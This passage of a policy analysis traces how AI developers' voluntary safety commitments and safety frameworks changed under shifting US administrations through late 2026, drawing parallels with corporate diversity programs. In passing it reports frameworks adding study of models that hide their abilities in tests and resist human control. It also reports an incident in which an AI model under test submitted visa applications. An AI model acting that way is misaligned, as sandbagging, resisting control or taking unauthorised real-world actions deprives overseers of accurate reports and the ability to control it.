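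President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, through Executive Order 14173, which also told agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. The certificate counts as material to payment, so a false one could expose a company to triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. The new order did not define which programs were unlawful.

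Companies responded within weeks. Google dropped its hiring targets for underrepresented groups in February 2025, citing its position as a federal contractor. In May, while awaiting FCC approval for its $20 billion purchase of a broadband company, Verizon told the commission that it would end its diversity programs. The FCC approved the purchase the next day. Other companies again renamed their programs. JPMorgan, for example, replaced "equity" with "opportunity." Costco kept its policy, and in January 2025 about 98 percent of its shareholders' votes went against a proposal that questioned it.

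Federal pressure was one of several causes. Ford, Lowe's and Harley-Davidson had cut back their diversity programs in 2024, after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions and a campaign by conservative activists. The programs had also lost some support among executives who had expanded them quickly in 2020. So it is hard to say how many companies would have retreated if the government had only stopped enforcing the old order.

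The cost model suggests why hostility should have a larger effect than indifference. The invented lender, which pays $3.0 million a year to test its model everywhere, keeps doing so if it puts the chance of later punishment above 16 percent. Suppose a hostile agency adds a 10 percent yearly chance of a $4 million penalty for tests that no state requires. The expected cost of testing everywhere rises to $3.4 million a year, and the lender keeps testing outside the strict states only if it puts the chance of later punishment above 24 percent.

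Hostility also makes the staff who defended a practice a liability, because investigators can easily find a department with the practice in its title, and it gives firms a reason to say less publicly. An employer that continues quietly looks the same from outside as one that has stopped, so public statements since 2025 probably overstate the retreat. Checking this will take several more years of workforce data.

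Federal agencies now treat some of AI companies' efforts to equalize a model's results between groups as possible discrimination or deception, but in 2025 they were mostly indifferent to testing models for dangerous abilities. If the record on employment practices is a guide, safety testing should have survived the change of government better than bias testing.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

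In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined by July 2024. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The other four commitments were to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, research social risks, and use AI for public benefit.

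In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, though it had joined only in July 2024. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, and eleven companies had no public evidence of meeting it. The paper gives that average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and its scores for individual companies are consistent with 17 percent.

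The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well may score low because it publishes nothing about its defenses, since a description could help a thief. Other scores are too high, because companies that made no images or audio automatically passed most of the items on labeling such content. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies did anything because of the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, although both groups had more than fifteen months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fit the commitments better.

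All the evidence dates from before January 2025, so it provides a baseline for the change of government but can't show its effect. Wang and colleagues point out that Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments. By their own terms, the commitments last until regulation covering the same issues takes effect, and Congress has passed none.

Soon after companies promised to publish safety reports, Google and OpenAI each released a model without an accompanying report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies kept publishing reports for most of their leading models. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, so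 each company could argue that it had kept its word, which is a weakness of the commitments as much as of the companies.

Cooperation with government testers held up better. According to Wang and colleagues, only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared nonpublic information with the government, through 2024 agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both companies kept working with it, and the testing now served national security and competitiveness. A new name and justification helped the work continue under a government that disliked the old ones, as had happened with equal-opportunity programs in the 1980s.

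Such practices rested on habit and reputation alone for only a short time. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Any practice a developer has kept since then may reflect those laws.

### Revisions to the companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's statement of which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three have revised their frameworks since the change of government.

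| | Loosened | Tightened | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Added areas of study, such as models that hide their abilities in tests; promised reports on safeguards | Usage rules deal better with persuasion; rivals may change the overall level of risk |
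| Google, February and September 2025 | Noted that its safeguards do much less good if other developers lack them | Raised recommended security for some abilities; added manipulation and resistance to human control; extended reviews to some internal uses | Research and experience with the earlier versions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to stop training stronger models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | Promised regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and outside review in some cases | Unclear test results, federal politics, and safeguards that no company can build alone |

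Under its clause on rivals, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. One careless developer could still lead another to lower its standards, just as exempt national banks led lenders still bound by state mortgage law to lower theirs after 2004.

Anthropic's change matters most because its old promise was the most expensive to keep in any of the three frameworks. Under the new version, the company would delay a model only if it believed that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued publicly that stopping would help nobody while competitors continued. Critics answered that a promise to stop has value only if the company must keep it when stopping is expensive.

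Anthropic published this revision on February 24, 2026, the day it received the Pentagon's ultimatum over military use of Claude. That week the company gave up a promise about its own training but kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, at the risk of losing it as a customer. Pressure from the Pentagon is a poor explanation for the first decision, since the framework did not contain the disputed limits. Competitors would gain ground if Anthropic stopped training, whereas refusing a use of Claude would at least keep Claude from serving that purpose, whatever rivals did.

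Some of the tightening was also burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a model for the first time, because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon. Days earlier it had narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to withstand some kinds of insider. The month's changes therefore can't be classed simply as loosening or tightening.

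### The June 2026 order on voluntary testing

Federal policy began to move back toward testing in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack into computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

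Developers do not have to take part in the program, and the order says its testing section does not authorize any licensing or approval requirement. Linklaters, a law firm, contrasts this with the mandatory duties in Biden's 2023 order. The new program is also narrower, because only hacking ability triggers it.

The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier, stricter draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing and that White House staff fought over the subject for weeks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the draft that the White House postponed in late May as nearly identical to the final order, so the bigger change may have come before then. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and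 Cybersecurity*.

Another law firm, Haug Partners, doubts that many developers will volunteer (*AI Regulation in Development?*, 2026). Thirty days is a long time for developers competing for customers, and it may be too short for thorough testing. Developers and officials may also disagree about which models qualify. But the firm notes that the government had restricted exports of some advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before lifting the controls around the start of July. Developers may hope to avoid similar surprise restrictions by showing officials their models early.

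The companies asked for more than the order gave. Haug Partners quotes OpenAI as saying that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments" and calling for mandatory evaluation. Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that companies would otherwise have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure. Both companies already tested their models, so they had the same commercial reason to want binding rules as to back state laws, though they may also have been sincere.

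*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that the framework was ready by August and that officials reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The number of models the government has tested under the framework is not public.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president said on that occasion that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry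 accord*. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

The government soon made further demands of developers. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's new AI task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

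The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a set agreed with the companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

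Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to check them. The Accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two, because it has dates and most of its signatories develop frontier models. It is still weak on public checking, since a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor whose task and findings the public may never learn.

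In the early 1960s about 300 companies joined Plans for Progress, a voluntary partnership with the Kennedy administration, and promised steps such as recruiting at Black high schools. Dobbin and Kalev report that the partnership did not last, while the binding duty on federal contractors remained for decades after it ended. Most of the companies that joined were contractors, so that duty may have been why they volunteered.

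### Politics, competition and new knowledge

Companies give several reasons for changing their safety practices, and the one that sounds best is not always the one that mattered. Comparing companies, and when each made its changes, helps to identify which reasons mattered.

The dates make it unlikely that the change of government in January 2025 was the main reason companies loosened their practices, though it may have made promises easier to relax. If politics were the main cause, companies should have loosened their practices after January 2025 and tightened them again from mid-2026. Some did loosen them, and Anthropic named the political climate among its reasons. But OpenAI had dissolved the team working on the control of highly advanced AI in May 2024, and Anthropic had lengthened the interval between its full safety assessments from three months to six that October, both while Biden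 was president. Google strengthened its framework twice during 2025.

The influence of competition is clearer in the texts. OpenAI and Anthropic both tied some of their commitments to the conduct of rivals, and Google made a similar but milder statement. Competition also explains which promises did not last. Testing a model's abilities helps a developer sell it, and Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Stopping work on a stronger model has no such benefit. The employers Miller studied likewise kept hiring methods that were useful to them. This explanation is hard to verify, however, because companies have an interest in blaming competitors and outsiders cannot see whether a rival's release forced a decision.

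Companies have often responded differently to the same new technical knowledge. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its list. Both had access to similar research, so the difference probably reflects different judgments about what a safety framework is for. New knowledge had a stronger effect on responses to hacking, where the models' growing ability was obvious to both companies and officials. That knowledge was also why the June 2026 order covered only hacking, so part of what looks like a political change was a response to the technology.

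The Accord will allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord in 2026. If they also hire outside safety auditors in early 2027, the six signatories may have done so because of customers, insurers or the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If only the signatories hire them, White House pressure becomes the better explanation.
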